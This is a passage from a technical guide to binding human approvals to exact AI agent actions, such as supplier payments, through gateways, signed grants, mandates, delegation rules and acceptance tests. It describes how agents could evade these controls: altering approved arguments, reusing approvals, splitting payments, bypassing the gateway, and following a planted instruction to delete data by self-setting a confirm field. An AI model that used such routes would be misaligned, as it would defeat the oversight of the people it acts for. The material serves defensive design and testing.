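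A program that compared the two sets of records did find all eight, but only 60 to 130 milliseconds after each one occurred, too late to prevent the effects. The test ran on one computer with recorded model outputs. Salas had also arranged for the outside system's list to be complete, which a real service may not guarantee.

The most direct protection is to give the gateway the only credentials that work. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) propose an architecture in which only one component holds credentials for making changes. They show that its records then cover every change, provided the company deploying it enforces the arrangement. They treat this enforcement as a condition of the deployment because no signature can reveal a change that nobody recorded. Rhodes and Kang work for the company AlphaBitCore, and the prototype they describe is preliminary.

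For the payments in this example, the company could take these steps:

1. List every login, key and program that can make the bank pay.
2. Cancel the ones the agent can reach, and issue new credentials only to the gateway.
3. Block the agent's network access to the bank.
4. Compare the bank statement with the gateway's records every day, and investigate any payment without a claimed approval.

Actions that appear only to read data can need the same treatment. Salas points out that a search request can send confidential data to another company, and nobody can undo the disclosure. If the agent puts customer names in a web search, the search has an effect even though it changes no record.

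### When an approved update changes something else

So far, the gateway has made sure that the approved command runs once, but the command can still have results that nobody approved. Zhang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology give the example of an agent that changes the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically whenever the invoice table changes, which inserts a notification. The command is exactly the approved one and the database reports success, but the approval didn't cover the notification.

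Their system, EffectMatch, compares the actual changes with the approved ones before making them permanent. For invoice 4711 it works like this:

1. The application lists the permitted changes in advance. Here there is one, the change of status.
2. EffectMatch checks that the approval is still valid and claims it.
3. It checks that it can observe or block every known route by which the command could leave a lasting effect. If it finds a route that it can't classify, it refuses to run the command.
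4. It runs the command in a database transaction, which it keeps open.
5. Special triggers record every write to the tables it watches, including writes by other triggers. EffectMatch also forces the database to run any checks it would normally leave until the commit, because those can cause writes too.
6. It compares the recorded changes with the permitted ones and reaches a verdict.

There are three verdicts:

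| Verdict | Meaning | Invoice 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| EXACT | The record of changes is complete and equals the approved list | Only the status changed |
| DIVERGED | The record is complete but differs from the list | A notification also appeared |
| INDETERMINATE | EffectMatch can't establish that the record is complete | Some evidence is missing |

EffectMatch commits the transaction only if the verdict is EXACT and a final check confirms that nothing relevant has changed. In the example, it cancels both the status change and the notification and saves the rejection, so that later programs don't act on the reported success. If an outside service can't hold a change back, a verdict of DIVERGED or INDETERMINATE can only stop the work that follows.

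The agent can't supply the list of permitted changes or report what happened, because it would then be checking its own work. EffectMatch also has to compare more than the number of writes to each table, since two imports of 200 customers would have the same counts even if one had a wrong name. The database tests therefore compared the values as well.

A file can still change after the comparison and before the commit. In one test, the researchers had EffectMatch check an invoice file with the status "paid", then swapped in a file with the status "cancelled". With the full system, all 20 attempts to commit the swapped file failed. When the researchers removed the link between the permission to commit and the file that EffectMatch had checked, all 20 attempts succeeded.

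### What the EffectMatch tests found

The largest test used 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks from the public benchmark STATE-Bench. The researchers replayed each task normally, with its first change left out, and with that change made twice. They ran each variant three times, for 618 runs per variant:

| Method | Correct final data in normal runs | Wrong results saved after an omission | Wrong results saved after a duplication |
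|---|---|---|---|
| Save whatever the tools produce | 618 | 354 | 138 |
| Discard the changes if a tool reports an error | 597 | 138 | 138 |
| EffectMatch | 618 | 0 | 0 |

Discarding changes whenever a tool reported an error caught none of the harmful duplications, because the tools reported no error in those cases. It also discarded 21 good results in which the agent had recovered from an error. Many omissions and duplications did no damage. For example, 264 of the 618 runs with an omission still ended with the correct data, and EffectMatch accepted them.

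These numbers show that EffectMatch can enforce a correct result once it has one. They give little guidance on how to write the list of permitted changes, because for the 206 tasks the researchers took the correct result from an earlier run without faults and gave it to EffectMatch as the target.

A smaller test of 12 tasks is more informative on this point. Before anything ran, the researchers worked out the permitted changes from the user's request, the initial data and the business rules. They tried four faults on each task: an omission, a duplication, a wrong value and a change to an unrelated field. Of the 48 combinations, 39 led to a wrong result, and the other nine were harmless duplications. EffectMatch rejected all 39 each of the three times they were run, 117 runs in total. It accepted the harmless duplications and every run without a fault.

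The researchers chose these 12 tasks because the requests left no choices open, and they wrote the calculations by hand. A company would have to write its own for each kind of action and include any automatic changes it wants to keep. For example, if the accounts database is supposed to add a line to a history table with every payment, the calculation has to include that line, or EffectMatch will reject every payment.

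Another test shows why a check before execution can't replace the comparison. The researchers made 38 pairs of cases that looked identical in advance, but one case in each pair had a hidden extra effect. They asked the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to approve or withhold each case. It withheld 30 of the harmful cases and the 30 harmless cases that looked the same. A more careful approver couldn't have told the cases in a pair apart either, because the difference appeared only when the command ran.

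All of these results come from the developers' own controlled tests. The business tasks ran in simulators, and the researchers introduced the faults themselves. Repeating a fixed sequence three times mainly shows that the software is consistent. The PostgreSQL version works only with a restricted setup in which the company has registered the tables, triggers and functions in advance. It also locks those tables until the transaction ends, so other programs may have to wait.

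GitHub was the only real outside service in the tests, and EffectMatch could do much less there. It read five fields of an issue after each change and stopped the next step if they were wrong or unavailable. It couldn't undo a change or establish who had made it. The same limitation applies to bank payments. For invoice 2093, EffectMatch could check the entry in the company's accounts before saving it, but it could check what the bank had done only after the payment.

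## Approving several actions at once

Invoice 2093 got its own approval, but the company may receive 200 supplier invoices a month. At the earlier figure of 5 euros per request, approving each one separately would cost 1,000 euros a month. Approvers also read less carefully when they see that many requests, and nobody may be awake when an agent works overnight. A single approval can cover several actions in four main ways:

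| Approval | What the approver fixes | What the agent can still choose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact batch | Every argument of every action | Nothing but the timing | 12 listed invoices |
| Fixed plan | The steps, their order and their conditions | Details that a step leaves open | Install build 881 on a test server, then on the live one if the tests pass |
| Grant with free arguments | Every argument except a few with limits | The values of those few | Payments to S-118 of up to 5,000 euros each |
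| Standing mandate | The tools, limits and period | Which actions to perform, and when | Office purchases this quarter, up to 2,000 euros |

An exact batch is the safest choice when all the actions are already known. The gateway computes a digest of each payment and lists the 12 digests, and the approver signs the digest of that list. Changing any payment changes the list's digest. The gateway should still claim each payment separately, so that a lost reply about one invoice doesn't delay the other 11. The approver still has to read 12 payments, but the display can help by showing the total and marking new payees.

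### What a wider approval gives up

With a grant or a mandate, the approver never sees the individual payment. The signature proves that they agreed to the limits, but not that they would have agreed to pay a particular invoice. Racioppi describes the worst case as a compromised agent using everything the mandate permits. An approver should therefore ask whether that would be acceptable.

Actions that are harmless separately can do damage together. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent repairing a failed deployment. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version of a program and to send customers to the selected version. If it does both without a review in between, customers get unreviewed code. A list of permitted actions can't prevent this, because sending customers to the selected version is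 the same action whether or not the review took place.

The gateway has to record the earlier steps and check the whole sequence. In Zhu and Wang's tests, a system that did so stopped all 48 sequences that had drifted from the approved task and completed the 48 matching harmless ones. This result depends on someone defining the permitted and forbidden outcomes in advance, as Zhu and Wang did.

### A grant for supplier S-118

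In a safe grant, every argument keeps its approved value unless the approver allows it to vary within a set bound. The grant also limits the number of uses, their total value and how long the grant lasts.

ASU follows this rule when an approver ticks "allow similar". The gateway builds the grant from the action on the screen, and the approver's signature covers its digest, so the agent can't widen it later. Only an amount, up to a cap, and text of limited length can vary. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. The grant works for one tool in one session. Kodathala and colleagues formally proved that a grant can never be used more times than it allows. Their proof doesn't cover the variable text, and even a short email body could contain a stolen password.

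Suppose the company now requires approval for every supplier payment, not only those above 5,000 euros. On Monday the approver signs this grant (the values are invented):

```
GRANT G-17
Fixed:   tool pay_invoice, runs as accounts-payable
         supplier S-118, payee_account ACCT-7731
         currency EUR, debit_account OPERATING-EUR
         speed standard
Free:    amount, up to 5,000.00 per payment
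         invoice, any unpaid S-118 invoice with a
         delivery note, each invoice once
Limits:  5 payments, 12,000.00 in total
         ends Friday 17:00
```

The words "each invoice once" are necessary because a grant permits several payments. Without them, the agent could pay one invoice twice and the gateway would count both payments as legitimate uses.

During the week the agent requests four payments, each for a different invoice:

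| Payment | Amount | Total if paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 euros | 4,800 euros | Paid |
| 2 | 5,200 euros | 10,000 euros | Refused, above 5,000 per payment |
| 3 | 4,900 euros | 9,700 euros | Paid |
| 4 | 2,600 euros | 12,300 euros | Refused, above 12,000 in total |

Refused payments don't count towards the total, and the agent can still ask for separate approval for them. A payment of 100 euros to any other account would also be refused, however much money was left.

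The agent can influence which invoice goes unpaid through the order of its requests. If payment 4 had come before payment 3, the gateway would have paid the 2,600 euros and refused the 4,900. If the company cares which invoice goes unpaid, it should use an exact batch.

### Reserving the money before paying it

Suppose payments 3 and 4 reach two payment workers at the same moment, after payment 1. Both workers read that the agent has spent 4,800 euros. One calculates a new total of 9,700 and the other 7,400, so both pay, and the real total is 12,300 euros. As with the double payment of invoice 2093, the gateway has to check and change the record in one step:

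```sql
UPDATE grants
SET    reserved = reserved + 260000, uses = uses + 1
WHERE  id = 'G-17'
  AND  spent + reserved + 260000 <= 1200000
  AND  uses < 5;
```

The amounts are in cents. The gateway pays only if the database reports one changed row. When the bank confirms the payment, the gateway moves the amount from "reserved" to "spent". If the bank rejects it, the gateway releases the reservation.

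*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) proposes standard messages for this process. It is an individual submission to the IETF, dated August 2026. Before acting, a program sends a request to a decision service, which checks the policy, reserves the budget, saves a record and returns a permit. The program then acts and reports the outcome.

When an action draws on several budgets, the service must check all of them before it reserves any. Suppose the company also has a daily limit with only 2,000 euros left. If the service reserved 2,600 euros from G-17 before checking the daily limit, it would refuse the payment but leave part of the grant reserved. A budget can also cover several tools, so an agent can't avoid the limit on `pay_invoice` by calling `bank_transfer`. If the service runs on several computers, they must all work from the same up-to-date figures.

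Reservations could let a program block legitimate payments by requesting permits and never using them, which would leave no trace at the bank. Saha therefore recommends a deadline on every permit that reserves money. If no report arrives by then, the service must record the expiry and release the reservation.

Under that rule, if the program pays and then crashes before reporting, the service releases the reservation even though the money has already left the account, and later payments can exceed the limit. For bank payments, it is safer to release a reservation automatically only if it is certain that the gateway never sent the payment. Otherwise the money should stay reserved until somebody has checked with the bank.

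AADP does not bind a permit to an exact action. Its permits contain no action digest, and the draft assumes the program will perform the action it requested a permit for. Saha plans a signed permit that includes the digest, but until that exists, a company would need to combine AADP's budgets with an execution contract.

### Limits on splitting and speed

An agent can also avoid a threshold by splitting one payment into several. Under the company's old rule, four payments of 4,600 euros would have settled invoice 2093 without anyone's approval, because each would have been below the 5,000-euro threshold.

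ASU counts actions together to prevent this. By default, it allows a user's agents five actions or 200 US dollars in 600 seconds, counting everything except reads. Beyond that, the gateway requires a new approval, even if a grant already exists. The default suits small purchases. G-17's first payment would exceed it, so the company would have to set a higher limit for its accounts department.

A time window limits the rate of spending but not the total, so a grant also needs a total limit. A day contains 144 periods of 600 seconds, so at the default of 200 dollars per period, an agent could spend about 28,800 dollars a day if no other rule in the policy required approval. The window should also slide, so that it always covers the last 600 seconds. If the count instead reset at 10:10, an agent could spend 200 dollars at 10:09 and another 200 at 10:11.

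The count of what an agent has already spent has to carry over when the grant changes. *Amend a mandate*, the payments company Dakota's documentation for its own product, describes this problem. Changing a limit used to require cancelling the mandate and creating a new one, which gave the agent a fresh budget. An early-access feature now adds a new version to the existing mandate, so an agent that has spent 9,000 of 10,000 dollars still has that spending on record after somebody changes the limit.

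### "Allow similar" with attentive and careless approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested what happens when an agent tries to use a grant for a different recipient. In the version of ASU without a phone, the agent had to request a separate approval because that version has no "allow similar" option.

| Simulated approver | Unwanted reuse without grants | Unwanted reuse with grants |
|---|---|---|
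| Attentive, but sometimes overlooks a difference | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Careless, approves without reading 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Without a grant, the attentive approver has to spot the new recipient in an ordinary request and misses it one time in five. A grant prevents this because the gateway compares the recipient with the signed one. The careless approver does worse with a grant because one tap without reading also approves its later uses.

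The exact numbers mean little, because the approvers' error rates are again assumptions and each result comes from only 20 trials. The mechanism is still plausible for human approvers, since a grant replaces many small decisions with one important one. That decision deserves more than a tick box under an ordinary payment. A separate screen could state the worst case in plain words, such as "The agent may pay S-118 up to 12,000 euros by Friday without asking again."

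### Shopping under a mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates for online shopping. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the specification has reached version 0.2, and development continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards.

A user who is present approves the final basket, which AP2 calls a closed mandate. A user who will be away signs an open mandate with limits, for example two concert tickets for at most 1,000 dollars. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for that exact purchase. The merchant receives both mandates and checks that the purchase fits the limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, not a language model, to make this check. The open mandate contains the agent's public key, so another agent can't use a stolen copy. The open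 mandate should also expire as soon as the task allows.

If the merchant can't tell whether a purchase fits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact basket. The company could use the same fallback when a payment falls outside G-17.

The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include permitted payees, a range for each amount, and a total budget for repeated use. Kodathala and colleagues found that the budget limits total spending only if the company running the check stores earlier payments and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments that are each below the budget both pass, even if their sum exceeds it.

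An agent might also use one open mandate for two purchases. To prevent this, AP2 forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again until it receives a rejection for the previous attempt. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker would ignore this rule. The company that provides the payment credentials should therefore keep its own record of which mandates an agent has used.

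### Temporary identities, signed mandates and fixed plans

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) uses the access controls of the system that the agent wants to change. The agent proposes a change, and if the policy allows it, OpenKedge creates a contract that limits the actions, the resources and the time. It then creates a short-lived identity with only those permissions. For example, an agent with permission to restart one server until 10:15 can't use that identity to delete the server. He and Yu report that this contained unsafe changes in their own simulation of a cloud service.

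Their "execution contract" sets limits on a range of actions, while the contract for invoice 2093 covers only one. Access controls also tend to distinguish actions and resources better than individual values, so an identity allowed to create payments can often create them for any amount. A short-lived identity is therefore a useful second barrier, but it doesn't replace the gateway's check of the digest or the grant.

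In Mandato, the person giving authority signs a list of tools that sets limits on their arguments and specifies whether calls to each tool run automatically, need confirmation or are forbidden. The limits can be exact values, lists, ranges or identifier prefixes, and no language model takes part in the decision, so each refusal is easy to explain.

Under Racioppi's definition, though, a call passes if it meets every limit in the mandate, so an argument without a limit can take any value. A mandate for email that restricts `to` but not `bcc` would allow the hidden copies described earlier. ASU's rule is safer because a forgotten argument stays fixed.

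*Bounded Execution Programs for Consequential Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes letting an approver sign a whole plan. Each step names either one exact action or a type of action that a separate, trusted checker must recognise. The plan also states which results of earlier steps allow a step to start, how often it may run, and how much of each budget it uses. In the draft's example, a plan for repairing a live system lasts one hour, and the agent can start the repair only after the inspection has succeeded.

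If a step's result is unknown, the next step can't start. The step's share of the budget also counts as used as soon as the request goes out, even if the result stays unknown, so money the agent has already spent isn't released. However, the charge for each step is fixed in advance, which works better for counting attempts than for payments of different sizes. If each payment to S-118 counted as 5,000 euros against a 12,000-euro budget, the plan would allow only two payments, even small ones.

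If the agent needs a step that isn't in the plan, the approver has to sign a new version. A fixed plan therefore suits routine work such as releasing software, but not an investigation in which each finding determines the next step. The draft is experimental and, like AADP, an individual submission. Schrock says that a signature on a plan doesn't show that the plan is safe or that the authoriser's goal was understood.

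### When a model decides what the user meant

People often make requests that are less precise than a grant, such as "cancel my stale jobs". *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a design in which a small trusted model decides what such a request covers.

A stronger model without tools plans the work and submits an "intent contract" for each step. The contract contains a goal of at most 100 words, an exact quotation from the user, and limits on where the step may write or send data. Code checks that the user wrote the quoted words. The trusted model then writes one tool call for the part of the goal that the user's words support. Nobody approves an exact action beforehand, so an intent contract is closer to a mandate than to an execution contract.

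The researchers compared this with two kinds of review. In both, the planner writes the command, and the small model can only approve or refuse all of it. In intent-visible review, the small model also sees the planner's goal and the quotation. In blind review, it doesn't. The tests used 96 requests to cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files:

| Method | Completed safely | Unauthorised action | Runs that changed anything | Share of those with an unauthorised action |
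|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract execution | 35 | 29 | 64 | 45% |
| Intent-visible review | 19 | 18 | 37 | 49% |
| Blind review | 32 | 25 | 58 | 43% |
| Strong model alone | 21 | 14 | 35 | 40% |

Contract execution completed more tasks than intent-visible review, but it also took unauthorised actions on more requests (29 versus 18), mostly because it acted more often. The intent-visible reviewer refused 154 steps, while the model carrying out contracts refused five. When either method changed something, it was wrong almost half the time.

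The reviewer had instructions to refuse when in doubt. When Wang and colleagues gave the contract-executing model a similar instruction and reran all 96 requests, it still took unauthorised actions on 30.

The instruction didn't help because the planner had already chosen the wrong jobs, which it then described clearly. The trusted model couldn't see the system, so it couldn't check which jobs were stale or whose they were. Every unauthorised action followed a request about a range of tickets, such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". When the request named exact jobs or a single ticket, no method took an unauthorised action.

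A gateway can avoid much of this by looking up the jobs itself and showing the user the exact batch. The user can then remove a job that belongs to a colleague before anything runs.

Contract execution had a clearer advantage when the planner added work nobody had asked for. In 30 small runs like this, it completed the user's task 27 times, compared with 16 for intent-visible review, and neither method did the extra work. The reviewer had to refuse the whole command, and the planner didn't always submit a smaller one. An approver who can accept individual items in a batch avoids this problem.

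These 96 requests came from only 16 templates, and each was run once, with one pair of models. An earlier round used the benchmark's original wording, which contained an unexplained term that caused many runs to stop for clarification. That round had fewer unauthorised actions, with 10 under contract execution and two under intent-visible review. The planner was cooperative throughout, so the tests don't show how either method would perform with a hostile one.

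### When an agent delegates to another agent

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent. For example, a purchasing agent that holds G-17 might ask a payment agent to settle the invoices. The payment agent should get no more authority than G-17 contains.

Under Racioppi's rules, the new mandate may cover only actions that the original covers, must keep all its conditions, and can't last longer. It also can't turn an action that needs human confirmation into an automatic one. The person who signed the original decides whether the agent may delegate at all and how many times the authority may be passed on. Before each action, the gateway has to check the whole chain of mandates back to that person, because a valid signature from the purchasing agent alone isn't enough to show that the action is authorized.

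These rules alone don't keep a total within its limit. Suppose the purchasing agent gives three other agents a mandate for 12,000 euros each. Each mandate is within G-17's limits, but together they allow 36,000 euros. Racioppi lists the effect of delegation on quotas as an open question.

The company could give each agent 4,000 euros of the budget. This works even if the agents use separate gateways, but it would block a payment of 4,600 euros even if most of the budget was unspent. Alternatively, all three agents could draw on G-17's balance. This uses the money more flexibly, but the gateway must reach the central record before every payment. A company that sends all its payments through one gateway already has such a record, so it should count every payment against the original grant.

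Zhu and Wang treat both delegating work and combining the agents' results as changes that need authorisation under the original task. Without this authorisation, one agent could select the unreviewed program and another could send customers to it, even if each stayed within its own instructions.

Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover delegation between agents. An agent could still give its private key to another agent, and a merchant couldn't tell which of them had signed the purchase. Keeping the key in a separate component that signs when the agent asks, but doesn't let the agent copy the key, would prevent this. That component could also record which agent made each request.

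## Testing whether approvals are really bound

To test whether an approval covers only one exact action, a tester has to change something after the approval and see whether the gateway refuses. An approved payment that goes through unchanged shows only that the software can pay, because it would also succeed if the gateway checked nothing.

### Check that somebody gets asked

Before testing the binding, the company should confirm that its agents ask for approval at all. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source programs that connect language models to MCP tools. By default, 32 of them run ordinary tool calls without any approval step.

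They also paired a sample of 269 tools that can delete data, send messages, move money or run commands with the 25 programs that people use directly. (The other 16 are toolkits for developers.) In an estimated 60.7% of the pairs, the default settings don't require anyone to approve the call. Including seven closed-source applications, which they judged from documentation alone, lowers the figure to 47.5%.

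One reason is that a tool's server and the program connecting to it each leave confirmation to the other. The server can request confirmation from the user, but only if the program passes the request on. Of 168 tools that request confirmation by default, 130 can still run without a human response when the program can't pass the request on.

Other tools wait for a field such as `confirm=true`, but this is not an approval because the model can set the field itself. In one experiment, a planted instruction told models to delete a second note but didn't mention the field. The models attempted the deletion 169 times and completed it 127 times.

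The first test is to send a payment that needs approval and confirm that it waits for approval. The company should repeat this in every mode it uses, because some programs request approval during an interactive session but not when they run unattended.

### The acceptance test

The tester needs a copy of the gateway connected to a test bank. Each test starts with a fresh approval of invoice 2093, given at 10:00 and expiring at 10:15, under decision version 3, policy version 12 and supplier revision 57. The tester then changes only one thing and tries to pay.

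| Test | Change made | Refusal expected | Record to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered argument | The resent amount is 81,400.00 euros | Action differs from the approved one | Both digests |
| Replaced decision | The approver issues version 4, a refusal | Decision out of date | Presented and current decision versions |
| New policy version | Version 13 takes effect | Policy out of date | Both policy versions and the request for a new decision |
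| Changed record | The supplier goes under review and back to active | State out of date | Revisions 57 to 59 and the fields each one changed |
| Lapsed expiry | The gateway's test clock moves to 10:15:00 | Approval expired | Expiry, time of the check, and no claim |
| Second use | The agent presents the approval again after the payment | Approval already used | One claim and one payment |
| Restored run state | The tester reloads the agent's run from before the payment and resumes it | Approval already used | The original claim, still in place |
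| Simultaneous use | 32 workers present the approval at once | 31 refusals | One claim and one payment |
| Different executor | A second gateway receives the contract | Wrong executor | The executor in the contract and the gateway's own name |

The tester should also check the test bank after every attempt. In their trials, Kodathala and colleagues similarly judged success from the records of the simulated services, never from the agent's report.

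The reason for each refusal also matters. If the tester changes the amount at 10:16, the gateway may refuse because the approval has expired, which doesn't show whether the digest check works. Wu and colleagues require a fixed order of priority for reasons, so that the same faulty request always produces the same code. During development, this requirement revealed that two of their programs classified a payment with an empty target differently, one as malformed and the other as inconsistent with the user's intent. A test that checked only for a refusal would have missed this difference.

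A gateway that refused every payment could pass the six tests in which no payment should go through, so other tests must require a payment to succeed. These include sending the approved payment unchanged and sending it with its fields in a different order. The tester can also check the tests themselves by switching off one check in a copy of the gateway, such as the comparison of decision versions, and confirming that the matching test fails.

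The tester should repeat the first test for every argument, and once with an extra argument that the approved payment didn't have. Software releases need two more tests, which follow from a rule in *Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for coordinating coding agents. They check that an approval stops working when the code changes, even if the branch name stays the same, and that an approval for the test environment doesn't work in production.

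Restoring the agent's saved run doesn't change the gateway's database, so restoring the database needs a separate test. Suppose the gateway pays at 10:03 and the company later restores a database backup from 10:02. The approval then looks unused, and its signature and digest are still correct, so the gateway could pay again. After a database restore, the gateway should cancel all open approvals before it makes any more payments.

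A used approval can also become usable again without a backup being restored. This happens if a reviewer's program reads the approval file, the gateway marks an approval as used, and the program then saves its older copy. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes an approval system for coding agents that prevents this with a lock covering the whole sequence of reading, changing and saving the file.

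### The audit of ten agent runtimes

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published an audit of ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's steps and pauses for approval. They wrote a test program for each and replaced the language model with a simple stand-in, so the results didn't depend on a model's behavior. They ran nine of the runtimes and only read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. The results table has twelve rows because CrewAI and AutoGen each have two ways to involve a human.

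The grade for binding depended on who could change the action after approval. A runtime failed if a program that could resume the run could also change the action. It got a partial grade if only a program that could write to its storage could change the action, and passed if neither program could. Edits an approver made to the arguments while approving didn't lower the grade.

To test single use, the researchers presented each approval again for the same call, for a different call, and after restoring an earlier state of the run. They could measure binding in eight rows:

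| Runtime | Version | Binding to the action | Single use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | Pass | Partial |
| LangGraph | 1.2.15 | Fail | Partial |
| Google ADK | 2.12.0 | Partial | Partial |
| Agno | 3.1.3 | Fail | Partial |
| Pydantic AI | 2.56.0 | Fail | Partial |
| CrewAI (check before each tool call) | 1.15.27 | Fail, low severity | Pass |
| AutoGen (approval of code) | 0.7.5 | Pass | Pass |
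| MCP Python SDK | 2.3.0 | Pass | Not applicable |

Three rows passed on binding, one was partial and four failed. "Partial" in the last column means that the approval worked only once in normal use but worked again after the researchers restored the run's state. This happened in five rows.

The three that passed lock the arguments before anyone can tamper with them. OpenAI's toolkit ties each call's identifier to one canonical set of arguments and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. AutoGen runs exactly the code that the approver saw, and the MCP toolkit keeps the arguments on the server. The four that failed either read the arguments at execution from a source that could still change, such as the saved conversation, or let later code edit them.

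A similar difference explains the results for single use. The CrewAI and AutoGen checks require a new approval for every call, so they have no stored approval to reuse. The other five keep the approval in the run's saved state.

Developers who use these runtimes can close several of the gaps themselves. They can store approvals outside the run, each with its own nonce, and let only a trusted service resume runs. If that service also runs the action from its own copy of the approved arguments, changes to the saved conversation won't affect what runs. These measures don't give outsiders a record they can verify. By the researchers' reading, none of the ten runtimes provides one, so a company that needs such a record has to add a signature.

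A system that passes the tests may still be vulnerable. Its approval code typically runs in the same process as the agent, so an agent that took over the process could bypass it. The researchers treat this as a failure by design and leave it out of the counts. They also wrote test procedures for three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor) but didn't run them.

A company should run the acceptance test again after every update, because results can change with each release and the list of affected versions may be incomplete. An earlier report named Agno 3.0.9 as the last version with the binding weakness, but the same test also failed on 3.0.10 and 3.1.3. Version 3.1.3 did fix a simpler form of repeated use.

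*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) later tested several of the same runtimes to see whether an approved call survives a pause, rather than repeating the audit. It describes cases in which the software never rescheduled the approved action after the pause. This is safer than running the wrong action, but the supplier still doesn't get paid. The payments that must succeed in the acceptance test should therefore include one that the agent resumes after a long pause.

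### What binding changed in ASU's trials

Kodathala and colleagues also compared nine approval designs, using versions of the same gateway that differed only in their protections. In the "unbound" version, the approver used a passkey on a separate device, as in ASU, but the approval covered the agent's run or session instead of one action's digest.

When the agent changed the arguments after approval, the attack succeeded every time with unbound approval and never with ASU. The results were the same when the agent reused an approval to make an 80-dollar payment twice. Both versions used a passkey, so the protection came from what the approval covered.

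The researchers describe this result as expected, and it is nearly true by definition. The script used one fixed technique for each attack, and it ran 20 trials for each combination of attack and design when the simulated approver behaved randomly. An attacker who tried many techniques might find one that works. The trials show that the gateway enforces its rules against these attacks, as the company's own acceptance test would.

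Binding didn't interfere with ordinary work in these tests. With simulated approvers, every bound design completed all 97 harmless tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and averaged 0.75 approval requests per task.

### What the Tamarin proofs establish

A proof can cover attacks that nobody thought to script. In the Tamarin model of ASU, the attacker chooses every tool call, sees everything the gateway returns, and can send it any message, over an unlimited number of sessions. The proofs use three hypotheses:

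- **Trusted display:** the approver decides from the gateway's description of the action and ignores the agent's explanation.
- **Closed registration:** only the person who holds the device can register a user's first passkey.
- **Honest page:** the approval page shows the same action that it asks the device to sign.

Different guarantees need different hypotheses:

| What holds in the model | Hypotheses needed |
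|---|---|
| The human approved the action before it ran | All three |
| The user's passkey signed the digest of the action that ran | Closed registration |
| An outsider accepts a receipt only if the user's passkey signed exactly its contents | Closed registration |
| Each approval runs at most one action | None |

The guarantee about the human's decision depends on the most assumptions, two of which concern what the person sees and reads. Each assumption is necessary for at least some of the results, because Tamarin found an attack whenever the researchers removed one. They checked 53 statements, and all came out as expected. Some were statements about weaker designs that the researchers expected to be false, so fewer than 53 are guarantees for ASU.

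The model leaves out nonces and expiry. Each approval has a fresh identifier, which already prevents a second use, and leaving out the nonce only makes the attacker's job easier. But because the model doesn't include time, it can't be used to prove that an approval stops working at 10:15.

The proofs cover a simplified model of the protocol. ASU's gateway is about 5,600 lines of Python, and a programming mistake in it could break a property proved for the model. A company that uses ASU therefore still needs to run the acceptance test, especially for the expiry and any version checks it has added.

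### EBL-Core's test run

These are the full results for the small transfer program that Wu and colleagues tested against their specification:

| Test | What they ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cases | 34 valid, malformed or forbidden requests | All 34 gave the expected decision and reason |
| Lifecycle and changes | 15 checks, including altered contracts, expiry, revocation and repeated use | All 15 gave the expected result |
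| Simultaneous claims | 100 trials, each with 32 requests for one approval | One success and one payment in every trial |
| Revoke or claim | 100 races between a revocation and a claim | One valid final state each time, and no payment after a revocation |

The test that sent 32 requests for each approval is a good model for a company's own test. Its 3,200 attempts produced exactly 100 payments. However, the program kept its records in memory, so a company has to repeat the test on its own database.

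A hundred trials may also be too few to find a rare timing fault. If a fault appears independently in a share p of trials, the probability that n trials all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that appears in 1% of trials has about a 37% chance of being missed in 100 trials. The company would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In the races between revocation and claim, the tester should also count how often each request is processed first. If the revocation is first every time, the two requests probably never overlapped.

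Wu and colleagues had a second program recompute each decision without calling the first. Both programs share the code for the canonical form and digest, so the check could miss an error in that code. A separately written program would be a stronger check, which the researchers list as future work.

### What a clean result can't show

In a similar test, Rhodes and Kang gave their checker altered execution records and records of actions that had skipped the gateway. It rejected every record in 10,000 trials of each kind. They say this confirms the mechanism and not a security property, because the checker rejects such records by design. More trials of the same kind would therefore add little.

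The acceptance test has the same limitation. It covers nine known changes, so it could miss a fault that depends on a different one. It also can't show that the delivery note is genuine or that the approver read the display.

Tests at the gateway cannot find payments that bypass it. To look for these, the tester has to use the agent's own logins and network access to try to reach the test bank directly. A failed attempt proves only that the route tried is closed, so the daily comparison with the bank statement is still necessary.

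### How much time the checks take

Computing time is a poor reason to skip these checks. Kodathala and colleagues measured 3.5 milliseconds for a call that needs approval and 3.4 milliseconds for checking the passkey's signature afterwards. Applying the policy took 0.036 milliseconds. These are medians of 300 runs and exclude network delay and the human's response time.

Rhodes and Kang measured a different prototype that checks each action and writes a signed record. It added about 2.7 milliseconds, raising the time for a single short call from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds and the total for a batch of 50 parallel calls from 61.2 to 63.9 milliseconds, or 4.4%. Both groups tested their own software on one machine, so a gateway that consults a remote database will take longer. Even ten times the added delay would be small compared with the minutes an approver may need.

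### Records that match an approval with a payment

An auditor who finds 18,400 euros on the bank statement has to work back to the approval. For invoice 2093, the log should contain at least these fields:

| Field | Invoice 2093 | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request and approval identifiers | R-88, A-2093 | Which approval the payment used |
| Approver and requester | `controller-04`, `ap-agent-2` | Whether the approver had the authority and was someone else |
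| Digest of the approved action | h1 | What the approver agreed to |
| Digest of the action sent | h1 | Whether the gateway sent the same action |
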